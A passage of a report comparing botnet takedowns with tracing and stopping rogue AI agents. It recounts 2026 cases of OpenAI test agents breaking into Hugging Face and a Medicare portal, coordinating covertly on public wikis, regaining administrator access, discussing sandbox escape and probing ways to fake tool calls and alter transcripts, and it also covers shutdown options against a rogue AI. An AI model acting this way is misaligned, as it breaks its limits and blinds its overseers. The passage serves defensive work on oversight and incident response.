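5. **Notify network providers.** Investigators pass on the addresses and connection times, and the providers work out which customers to warn. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, often coordinates this work.

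Step 3 creates a sinkhole. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, defines sinkholing as redirecting infected computers from the criminals' servers to ones that defenders control. A sinkhole doesn't necessarily let defenders send commands to the infected computers. Kimwolf devices accept only commands that carry the operators' digital signature, so XLab could watch them connect but couldn't tell them to delete the malware.

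### Why a count of addresses is not a count of machines

Changing addresses inflate the total, as they do in the scans for exposed AI models. A television box that gets a new address every day is counted three times in a three-day count. Infected boxes behind the same home router are counted as one, which lowers the total. A sinkhole also misses devices that are switched off or that use a different command domain.

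XLab saw about 1.36 million addresses on 3 December, 1.83 million on 4 December and 1.5 million on 5 December. It concluded that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices. The peak came on a day when somebody else had taken down some of the botnet's other domains, which drove more devices to XLab's server. The estimate is reasonable, but a single day's total can count the same device twice if it used two addresses.

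Daily connections later fell to about 200,000 because the operators had given the other devices new command addresses. XLab could no longer see those devices, but they were still infected.

Infected machines can be hard to count even when malware gives each one its own identification number. GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords, assigned such numbers, but researchers' monitoring tools had joined the network under many false ones. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the takedown, therefore removed duplicates by both number and IP address. It still counted more than 2 million infected machines and called this a lower bound. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* cites researchers' estimates of 500,000 to 1 million.

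Reported sizes differ most for old botnets. CyberScoop reported that Sality, which first appeared in 2003, had infected more than 11 million devices, but CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* gives 11 million as the number of IP addresses seen over the botnet's lifetime. About 15,000 machines were infected at the time of the takedown in August 2026.

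### Emotet and its central servers

Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold access to the infected computers to other criminals. They controlled the computers through several hundred servers around the world, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). To take the botnet down, police in several countries had to gain control of those servers in the same week.

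According to a sworn statement for an FBI search warrant, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, foreign police entered Emotet's servers and found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to be infected. In late January 2021, they replaced the malware on the servers with their own file. Infected computers downloaded this file as a routine update, and it cut them off from Emotet's operators. In April, a module from the German federal police uninstalled Emotet itself, according to Tech Newsday's *Emotet Malware Removed Worldwide By Law Enforcement Agencies* (2021).

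Because every computer infected with Emotet accepted commands from the same servers, police could list the victims and send them a fix. But the fix, sent in January, did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed, and some of the people behind Emotet remained free.

Ten months after the takedown, Emotet returned. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reported that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing it on computers TrickBot already controlled. *Emotet Redux*, by Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the telecoms company Lumen, says the command servers were back in November 2021 but the number of infected machines didn't grow much until January 2022. By March, the new Emotet had infected about 130,000 machines in 179 countries, according to Lumen figures in The Hacker News (2022). That was about 8% of the earlier total, though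 the earlier count covered a longer period.

### GameOver Zeus and Sality, which had no central server to seize

In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected computers pass instructions to one another. Each computer infected with GameOver Zeus kept a list of others, called its peers. If none of them answered, it used a formula that generated 1,000 domain names a week. The operators could run the same formula, register one of those names and regain contact.

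CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) describes how investigators blocked both routes. They worked out the formula and redirected the domain names it would generate. They also spread a false list of peers through the network, so that infected computers connected only to the sinkhole. At the same time, police took the operators' servers offline, because otherwise they could have regained control within hours.

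According to *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks*, Ukrainian authorities copied key command servers on 7 May 2014. US prosecutors obtained criminal charges on 19 May and civil court orders on 28 May, and the main operation began on 30 May. The operators tried to keep control throughout the weekend. By Monday, investigators had freed more than 300,000 computers from the operators' control, although the malware was still on them.

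Cleaning the infected computers took much longer. About six weeks later, *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that nearly all active infected computers were contacting only the court-approved server. Internet providers and owners had reduced the number of infections by 31%. At that rate, removing half of them would take about 11 weeks. The malware's developers released a new version without the peer-to-peer network on 10 July, but they had to start again because they still did not control the old network, according to the security company Sophos.

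Investigators used a similar method against Sality on 31 August 2026. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that each infected computer kept a list of peers, checked every 40 minutes whether they were online, and eventually dropped those that didn't respond. It added any publicly reachable machine that answered correctly. CrowdStrike could therefore join the network, get the real peers removed from the lists and put its own servers in their place.

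Most computers infected with Sality were behind firewalls or home routers, where CrowdStrike couldn't contact them, so it had to wait for them to contact one of its servers. This let it find machines that an internet scan would have missed.

Sality's operator could not fix the weakness because the malware spread by attaching itself to program files, and a corrected version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. Even so, a CrowdStrike researcher told Reuters that Sality was the company's most complex botnet takeover.

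### Kimwolf's instructions on a blockchain

Kimwolf's operators turned to a blockchain after unidentified parties took down their command domains at least three times. They lost a domain on 4 December 2025, and two days later XLab captured a new version with six other domains. After another loss on 10 December, they began storing the address of their command server in the Ethereum Name Service, a directory on the Ethereum blockchain. A blockchain is a public record kept by many computers around the world, so no single company can delete an entry. If someone shuts down the server, the operators can change the entry, and the devices will look up the new address.

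Nobody can block the blockchain entry. XLab says the same of the whole channel, but other parts of it are more vulnerable. Anyone can read the entry, so investigators learn the new address as soon as the devices do, and the address leads to an ordinary server that a hosting company can switch off. The devices also need a gateway to read the blockchain. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five public gateways listed in a version of the malware from February 2026. The owners of those gateways could refuse to look up the entry, though two samples also listed a sixth gateway, which the botnet's operators probably ran themselves. If the lookup failed, the malware tried an onion service on Tor.

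Unit 42 noticed that several of the servers behind the blockchain entry presented the same cryptographic key to anyone who connected. A search for that key led to 22 servers in one block of addresses, which location data placed in Saint Petersburg. A network provider could also notice a television box consulting a blockchain, because that is unusual behavior for such a device.

CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes the takedown of another botnet that used a blockchain. Glassworm infected software developers' computers and could send them instructions through the Solana blockchain, a file-sharing network, the titles of Google Calendar events and direct connections to servers. CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation disrupted all four channels at once on 26 May 2026, because any channel they missed could have restored the others. Infected machines now contact a CrowdStrike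 server. The takedown shows that such a botnet can lose its command channel, but CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it dealt with the blockchain entries, which others would need to know to repeat the result.

### The 2026 action against Aisuru and Kimwolf

Aisuru is an older botnet of routers, cameras and similar devices, and XLab attributes it to the same group as Kimwolf. Both could launch distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic from huge numbers of devices. The largest attacks reached a record of about 30 terabits per second.

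Kimwolf grew quickly because it could reach devices behind home routers. Its operators used residential proxy services, which relay customers' traffic through other people's home connections, to reach television boxes that accepted commands without a password. XLab found infected devices in 222 countries and territories, with the largest shares in Brazil (15%), India (13%) and the United States (10%). By January 2026, the number of infected devices had passed 2 million, according to ThaiCERT's *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* (2026).

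On 19 March 2026, American investigators seized domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure belonging to Aisuru, Kimwolf and two rivals, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts the four botnets' combined size at more than 3 million devices, including hundreds of thousands in the United States. Canadian and German police acted against suspected operators the same day, and about 20 companies and other organisations helped. The department did not say how many devices the operation freed, and its announcement doesn't mention the blockchain entry. Unless police have the key that controls the entry, somebody could still point it at a new server.

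Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa in May on suspicion of running the Kimwolf botnet. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the US government says investigators linked him to it through IP addresses, account information, payment records and messages obtained from companies by legal process. He had done little to separate his criminal identity from his real one. The case has not gone to trial.

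The market for such attacks survived. An earlier KrebsOnSecurity (2026) report says several other botnets had already copied Kimwolf's way of spreading and were competing for the same devices. In June, StormWall, which sells protection against DDoS attacks, said the takedown had brought no improvement in Russia, according to CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026). StormWall has a commercial interest in saying so, and attacks on Russian targets might have come from other botnets all along.

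### Hijacked home devices as relays

XLab's monitoring of Kimwolf's commands showed that the botnet, though famous for its attacks, mostly relayed traffic for other people. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware* describes SocksEscort, a business that did the same through thousands of hijacked routers. Investigators stopped it by seizing a few dozen of its domains.

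Governments use hijacked routers too. The KV botnet carried traffic for hackers working for the Chinese state, and a related network called JDY scanned the internet for vulnerable systems. After researchers exposed the KV botnet in December 2023 and the US government acted against it that winter, its main part largely stopped working. JDY fell to about 650 devices in January 2024, but Black Lotus Labs reported in 2026 that it had since grown to more than 1,500, most of them in the United States.

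The JDY botnet used to consist of two models of Cisco router and now includes equipment from at least seven manufacturers. Its operators reach their command servers through Tor. Most of the addresses it scanned belonged to networks of the US military and associated organisations. The operators spread the scans across many home and small-office devices so that a target is less likely to recognise and block any one device.

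The American action was aimed at the KV part of the network, so the growth of JDY is only limited evidence that it failed. But the growth does show that a group can enlarge one part of its infrastructure after losing another. JDY also grew slowly, adding about 850 devices in about two years, perhaps because a small network is enough for scanning and attracts less attention.

### The legal basis for redirecting and cleaning devices

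In the United States, investigators can seize a domain or server with a warrant. To redirect computers infected with GameOver Zeus, the Justice Department also obtained civil orders under federal laws against continuing fraud and illegal interception of communications. The orders let the FBI collect the victims' IP addresses and share them with computer emergency response teams and companies that could help with the clean-up. The department says it never looked at the contents of victims' computers.

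An American court order doesn't give the FBI power over a server in Ukraine or the Netherlands, so each country's authorities have to act under their own law. More than ten countries took part in the GameOver Zeus operation.

Changing something on a privately owned device is a more serious step, because the owner is a victim who hasn't agreed to it. The main American authority is Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which since December 2016 has allowed a single judge to authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners. The FBI used such warrants against the KV botnet to delete malware from hundreds of American routers and block reinfection. Restarting a router removed the block, so an owner who did nothing else could lose the protection without knowing it.

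Rule 41 covers searching computers and seizing or copying information, but doesn't mention repairs. The government argues that deleting malware is a form of seizure. Judges approve warrants for these deletions without hearing from the computers' owners, so the argument has rarely been tested in contested cases.

In the Emotet case, victims' computers fetched the file themselves from servers abroad, so police avoided sending anything to them directly. The Justice Department said the operation affected only what Emotet's operators had installed, not the computer owners' information.

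That distinction would be harder to draw with AI. If a rogue agent brings its own files to a hijacked computer, they resemble malware. But if it uses a model that the computer's owner had downloaded and left open to strangers, deleting the weights would destroy the owner's legitimate property. A warrant would have to be limited to deleting the agent's instructions and memory, or to closing the connection it used to reach the model.

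### How long the operations took

| Botnet | First seen | Takedown | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sality | 2003 | August 2026 | About 23 years |
| Emotet | 2014 | January 2021 | 6 to 7 years |
| GameOver Zeus | September 2011 | May 2014 | 2 years and 8 months |
| Aisuru | Second half of 2024 | March 2026 | 15 to 19 months |
| Glassworm | Early 2025 | May 2026 | About 16 months |
| Kimwolf | October 2025 | March 2026 | 5 months |

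These periods include long stretches when few or no people were working on a takedown, so they don't measure how fast investigators could act in an emergency. The technical work can be much quicker. XLab had a working sinkhole 38 days after it received its first Kimwolf sample. Once investigators know where a command server is, a cooperative hosting company can switch it off the same day.

Even five months would be far too slow against an AI system that copied itself freely. A population that doubled every week would grow about two-millionfold in that time if it didn't run out of hosts. Cleaning machines at the GameOver Zeus rate would shrink a population only if it took longer than 11 weeks to double. Investigators would have to stop the copying first, by disconnecting the copies or closing the weakness they used to spread.

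### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Kimwolf program that Unit 42 analysed is 1.7 megabytes, about one four-thousandth the size of a 7 GB model. Most hijacked routers and television boxes can hold a program of that size but not a capable model, so a rogue agent would use them mainly as relays. An investigator who follows the agent's IP address may therefore find a television box that keeps no logs, in the home of somebody who has never heard of the agent.

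Investigators would next try to find out who controls the relay. A sinkhole or a seized command server may show this. If the agent rents its relays from a criminal service, that service may also have a customer account and a record of payment. In the Kimwolf case, the evidence US authorities cite against the suspect came from company records, not from the millions of infected devices. A rogue agent might have no human operator to arrest, but it would still need accounts and money for much of what it did.

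Hijacked computers powerful enough to run a model would be easier to find than relays. A model would make a gaming computer hot, noisy and slow, giving its owner a reason to investigate, whereas a DDoS program can run unnoticed for months on a device that nobody looks at. This should keep a botnet of AI hosts much smaller than Kimwolf, although even a few thousand machines would be a serious problem.

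The biggest difference between a botnet and a running AI system is what happens after a takedown. A Kimwolf device that loses its command channel waits for instructions, so the attacks stop even though the malware remains. That is why investigators could count 300,000 GameOver Zeus computers as freed after one weekend. An AI copy with its own weights doesn't need instructions from a server. If it were cut off from the other copies, it could carry on with its task or start looking for them. A sinkhole would still produce a list of addresses, but somebody would then have to stop those machines one by one. Agents that depend on a model running elsewhere are more like ordinary bots.

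An AI system could also change its methods faster than criminals do. Kimwolf's operators needed about two days to replace lost domains, and Sality's protocol stayed the same for two decades. A capable agent might write a new protocol within minutes. Investigators could not simply join its network if its copies checked one another's identity, which Sality's didn't. None of these botnets was run by an AI, so the takedowns provide no evidence of how well investigators would cope with one that was.

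Speed would help the agent less if investigators had already taken over every channel, as they did with Glassworm, because the new version would have no way to reach the other copies. Separated copies could try to guess where the others would look for them, and identical copies might well make the same guess. But investigators who had captured one copy could run it in isolation and see which place it chose.

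## How rogue agents were traced in 2026

In 2026, several groups of AI agents acted on other people's websites and servers without permission, and outsiders had to work out who operated them. In the best-documented cases, the operator was OpenAI, which was training or testing the agents at the time. These cases involved AI systems, whereas no AI ran the botnets that police dismantled, but they test only the early part of a trace, from an action to an operator. Nobody had to find the hardware, because OpenAI could switch off its own machines.

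### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking ExploitGym, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour.

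Hugging Face got much of this record from the agents' side. While stopping the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the container on Modal's cloud where they had worked, then matched those logs to its own. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, but Hugging Face deciphered most of them using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. It had first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work on safety grounds, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

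Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement. By then it had recognised that the agent program resembled those used in security research, but it still didn't know which model the program used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model without any. In fact OpenAI was running its own models in an internal test, with their safeguards deliberately reduced.

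OpenAI, by contrast, knew about the agents but not the victim. On 27 June, 12 days before the first action in Hugging Face's timeline, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test. After a second incident on 5 July, OpenAI took a server offline and fixed some weaknesses, then resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. On 17 July, after learning of Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

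OpenAI discovered the connection between its agents and the Hugging Face intrusion almost by accident. On 19 July, another alert led its responders to ExploitGym agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and they began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. The responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, and learned that it had already revoked two because an intruder had taken them. Willison (2026) reconstructed this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference.

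Matching credentials alone were not conclusive, because two separate intruders could have found the same publicly exposed ones. But Hugging Face had also found the same outside storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. Together, the three matches left little doubt that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

Hugging Face's own evidence therefore contained a clue pointing to OpenAI. It isn't publicly known whether Hugging Face's staff had spotted the server's name before the call or recognised its importance only afterwards. A name like that is easy to miss among thousands of events, particularly if nobody suspects a well-known AI company.

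Without that name, an outside investigator might have had to request records from each service the agents used. OpenAI (2026) said on 28 July that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one as a relay and one for storage, and only read data from the other two. The agents had also used public websites for sharing text and taking screenshots.

The attack on Hugging Face ended a week before anybody identified the operator. METR (2026) found that it wound down after many of the agents' test runs ended on 12 July. Hugging Face was also removing the intruders' access around then. OpenAI had not yet decided to stop the agents and was still running ExploitGym on 19 July.

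OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that their review covered only about a week around the breach. The account of how OpenAI realised its agents were responsible therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

### The German wiki

DseWiki, a 25-year-old German wiki for programmers, had received only about 20 edits in ten years, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. On 24 May 2026, AI agents began posting links there, and they later used it to share answers and advice on their tasks. In the week beginning 16 June, they made about 13,000 edits. When they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages, they made backup copies. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last flurry on 1 and 2 July.

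The wiki's moderator had noticed the posts by 2 June but treated them as spam, although The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that nobody noticed until late August. The moderator's reaction was reasonable for a volunteer who wanted a clean website and had no reason to suspect an AI company.

*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers identified the agents' posts through a deliberate search. After the Hugging Face breach, they wondered whether more agents had left traces on the web. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, to list kinds of website where an agent with restricted access might still be able to leave a message, and then checked examples of each kind.

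The researchers published their findings on 4 September. They had found about 18,000 posts under 3,700 names that the agents had chosen for themselves. Three kinds of evidence pointed to OpenAI.

The account names were the most obvious clue. Roughly half of them referred to OpenAI, as in "OpenAIResearcher". But anyone can choose such a name, including a prankster or another company's agent.

The second clue was the network addresses. About 98.5% of the nearly 17,000 edits by agents came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses. But many other companies use Azure too. If one operator was behind all the edits, it chose its cloud only once, so the number of edits adds little to the evidence. If a quarter of the other possible operators also used Azure, the addresses would multiply the odds that OpenAI was responsible by about four at most.

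The timing of visits to the wiki was stronger evidence. According to the technology site tbreak, the researchers found visits from OpenAI addresses on 21 June, just before the edits stopped. They concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably found the posts and shut the agents down. The edits could also have stopped because a training run happened to finish that day, but that wouldn't explain the visits.

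None of this proved the link to OpenAI. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers called it an educated guess, which OpenAI later confirmed. Microsoft could probably have determined in June whether the link was real by checking its customer records, but a volunteer can't force Microsoft to hand them over.

OpenAI has not said when it learned about the wiki. Unnamed sources told Reuters in September that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. If the visitors on 21 June were OpenAI staff, somebody at the company knew 75 days before the public did. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, but did not say when.

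### Matching names, phrases and questions across websites

The researchers also published the posts they had collected. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, was sharing sites that the report hadn't mentioned. He had given the posts to his AI agent and told it to search other sites for the same odd names and phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*.

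Reuters reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups. Satter and Seetharaman, in *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, describe three kinds of match that many of them relied on:

- strings of data from the German wiki that also appeared on another site at around the same time
- identical or similar usernames
- messages about the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa

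Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others. Two unrelated people are very unlikely to type the same long, random-looking string, but many students might look up cancer rates in Iowa. A match from June is also stronger evidence than one from after 4 September, when the researchers published the agents' phrases and anyone could have copied them.

Most of what investigators found was small. Agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki set up by a high school teacher. On text-sharing sites, investigators found more than 100 messages about an Iowa cancer task. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) also describes a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that recorded tens of thousands of requests for a single news page. The agents had written their database queries into those requests, along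 with somebody's access key. An agent can therefore leave evidence in a public log without posting a message.

The investigators' totals differed. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit, counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Ecologists combine two such counts to estimate how many animals both surveys missed, and the same formula would work here:

estimated total = sites on list A × sites on list B ÷ sites on both lists

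The estimate would be about 28 if 15 sites were on both lists, and 46 if only nine were. Reuters didn't report the exact overlap, though it said that most investigators had identified a common core of sites. The formula also assumes that the searches were independent. These all started from the same wiki, which probably led them to many of the same sites and would make the estimate too low. They would also have missed any agents that used different names and phrases. Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

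By 10 September, nobody had tied most of the new sites to a company. A shared phrase suggests that the same group of agents used two websites, but it doesn't show who ran the group. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, so the case against it on any other site depended on how closely the posts there matched those on the wiki, which was often hard to judge from only a handful of posts.

Volunteers could read the messages but often had no record of where they came from. In some cases they found IP addresses, which again led to Azure. To go further, they needed help from the sites' owners or from OpenAI. Reuters tried to reach several owners of obscure sites and got no reply. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him. OpenAI didn't answer Reuters' question about how many sites its agents had used.

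### The cases Transluce found

Later in September, OpenAI confirmed further cases. The evidence this time was public records from urlquery.net, which Transluce, a research lab that works on AI oversight, had examined. The service visits a web address on a user's behalf and checks whether it is safe. Agents had used it as a proxy to reach other websites.

Transluce found tens of thousands of queries apparently made by AI agents. In three cases from May and June, agents had probed websites for weaknesses while collecting ordinary data. The targets were an Australian government health website, the University of New Mexico's digital library and Data USA, which publishes public statistics. Transluce found no evidence that these attempts succeeded. OpenAI confirmed all three cases, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May*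 (2026).

The earliest query, from 6 March, was an agent's search for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It came more than two months before the first posts on DseWiki and more than six months before Transluce published the records. Outsiders could have found the query in March but had no reason to look.

The records also strengthen the case that a single operator was behind the agents on both sites. From April, agents using urlquery.net sought many of the same data sources as those on the German wiki. Traffic from both groups collapsed on the same day, which would be unlikely if their operators were unrelated. Transluce reported similar queries as late as 16 September, but these could have come from someone else, since OpenAI's confirmation of the three cases doesn't show that it ran every agent in the records.

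### The Australian Medicare portal

In the Medicare case, the victim did not notice the intrusion. Early on 19 June Canberra time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

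Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, in an email to an inbox where the public can report security problems.

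Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and read the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. It confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), Services Australia didn't ask OpenAI for more details until 22 September.

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. A company needs time to check what happened, but a short warning would have let Services Australia fix the portal and preserve its own logs. Those logs may be the only independent check on OpenAI's statement about what the agent saw.

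### Where the time went

| Case | When the agents acted | When the operator found out | When an outsider noticed | When the public learned whose agents they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Alert about the same test on 27 June; link to the victim on 20 July | By 16 July | 21 July |
| DseWiki | 24 May–2 July | Possibly 21 June | 2 June, as spam; late August, as AI agents | 4 September |
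| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September, from OpenAI's email | 23 September |
| Transluce's three cases | May and June | Not public | By 23 September | 23 September |

The Hugging Face case was the quickest because the victim noticed, investigated and went public within a week. OpenAI could then compare the two sets of evidence. Identifying the operator still took 11 days from the first recorded action.

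In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. The reporting delay was a choice, and a company could cut it to hours in an emergency. Finding the breach faster would be harder, because OpenAI had to pick out one agent's misbehaviour from an enormous number of runs with no complaint to work from.

These delays would be dangerous if an agent copied itself. If its copies doubled every week, one copy would become about 4,000 in 12 weeks, which is about how long it took for Services Australia to hear about the Medicare breach.

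An operator that watches its own network closely can be much faster. In late July, agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing began acting outside the limits of the test. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's monitoring flagged traffic from a test machine to Tor. Staff began reviewing it within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour, according to Noqta. Tor hides where traffic is going, but the institute only needed to see that one of its own machines was using it. AISI later identified 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. The earliest were from 25 July, so up to three days passed before anyone noticed.

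### Why these agents were easier to trace than others might be

The agents mostly didn't hide who they were. On DseWiki they wrote in plain language and often included "OpenAI" in their names. Those that attacked Hugging Face encrypted many of their commands and used relays, but they left logs on the container they had worked from. An operator trying to stay anonymous would avoid such obvious mistakes.

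The known cases are a biased sample. Volunteers found agents that wrote distinctive text on public pages, many of which hardly anyone else was using. They would probably miss an agent that posted 20 messages under ordinary names on a busy forum. These cases therefore can't show what share of rogue agents outsiders would catch.

OpenAI itself gave the final confirmation in the cases that outsiders attributed to it. If it had denied responsibility, the researchers would have had a strong circumstantial case about the wiki and a much weaker one about most of the other sites. Police could have traced the Azure addresses through Microsoft, but that route would not have existed for agents running on hijacked home computers.

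No public evidence shows that any of OpenAI's models left the company's servers, so OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing. Agents had installed a control program on some of Hugging Face's machines, but the program did nothing except fetch commands every five seconds and carry them out. Without a model elsewhere to write those commands, it would have been idle, as an ordinary bot is when it receives no commands.

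Even on its own servers, OpenAI couldn't undo everything by ending a run. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found a key and some code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Responders therefore have to stop the agents and also remove what they leave behind.

An agent's own records may be inaccurate. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had looked into tampering with their transcripts and had found a working way to fake tool calls, the requests through which an agent acts. Logs from the network or the victim are a useful check, because an agent can't change them unless it has also broken into the machines that keep them.

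## Government exercises and emergency shutdown powers

OpenAI could stop its agents in 2026 because they ran on its own servers. If an operator refused to act, or no longer controlled the machines, a government would have to step in. It would need to know what to switch off and have the legal power to do so. Evidence on both points comes from exercises, studies of the options and the laws.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

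RAND, an American research organisation, rehearsed such a crisis four times starting in spring 2025, with different participants each time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise. Each run took two hours and was designed for 10 to 16 people, who played senior members of the US National Security Council and needed no preparation.

In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the organisers revealed that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had since spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

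Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's help within days to lock down networks. A government can hardly ask for China's help while mobilising against it, so a wrong attribution could rule out the response that would work. Participants therefore also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating datacentres that might be compromised.

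They wanted a plan to identify compromised systems, track them and shut them down, and said the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out. They also said the government would depend on network owners for information, and perhaps on AI companies for expertise.

A tabletop exercise like this can show which questions officials ask first and which decisions depend on the answers, but not whether investigators could trace the attack, because the organisers supplied the answer after a fictional week. In the Hugging Face case, identifying the operator took 11 days, even though it was a well-known company that cooperated. The exercise also doesn't show how likely such a crisis is. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND may let future participants attribute the attack quickly,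 which would better test how much attribution changes their decisions.

### Options when nobody can find the machines

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do about a catastrophic AI system that had spread around the world. Vermeer, who also worked on the exercise, chose three measures that might have global reach and that the country might be able to take alone at short notice. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to datacentres, so it doesn't assess shutdown in general.

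The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At its full strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. But the pulse from a single explosion exceeds 75% of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

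Even then, the processors might survive. A metal-clad building without windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and large datacentres may be similarly well shielded. The pulse could therefore leave the processors working but destroy the power grid that people would need to fight back. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the launches for an attack on them.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but hard to do. Vermeer examines three methods:

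- **Withdrawing routes.** The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that tell other networks where to send traffic. The US government would need control of nearly all these companies at once, and many are foreign.
- **Disabling domain names.** Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run the root servers of the system that turns domain names into IP addresses. Other computers keep copies of the answers, so most lookups would probably fail only after about a day. An AI system could also use IP addresses directly.
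- **Disconnecting cables and exchanges.** More than 1,000 exchange points connect the world's networks, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would find other routes.

None of these methods would stop a copy that had its own weights, though they could slow its spread. They would also cut investigators off from the logs and foreign colleagues they need to trace it.

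The last option is to use other AI against the rogue AI. One kind of program, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, a "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter could run on whole datacentres, while its target would be limited to the machines it could hijack. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, but nobody has built them, and an AI system capable enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself be hard to control.

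Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is reliable and recommends that countries plan coordinated local responses in advance. Vermeer also writes that if authorities could identify specific targets, other measures would probably do less collateral damage than a nuclear pulse. Tracing is valuable even if it finds only some of the machines, because measures that work without locating them also harm everyone else.

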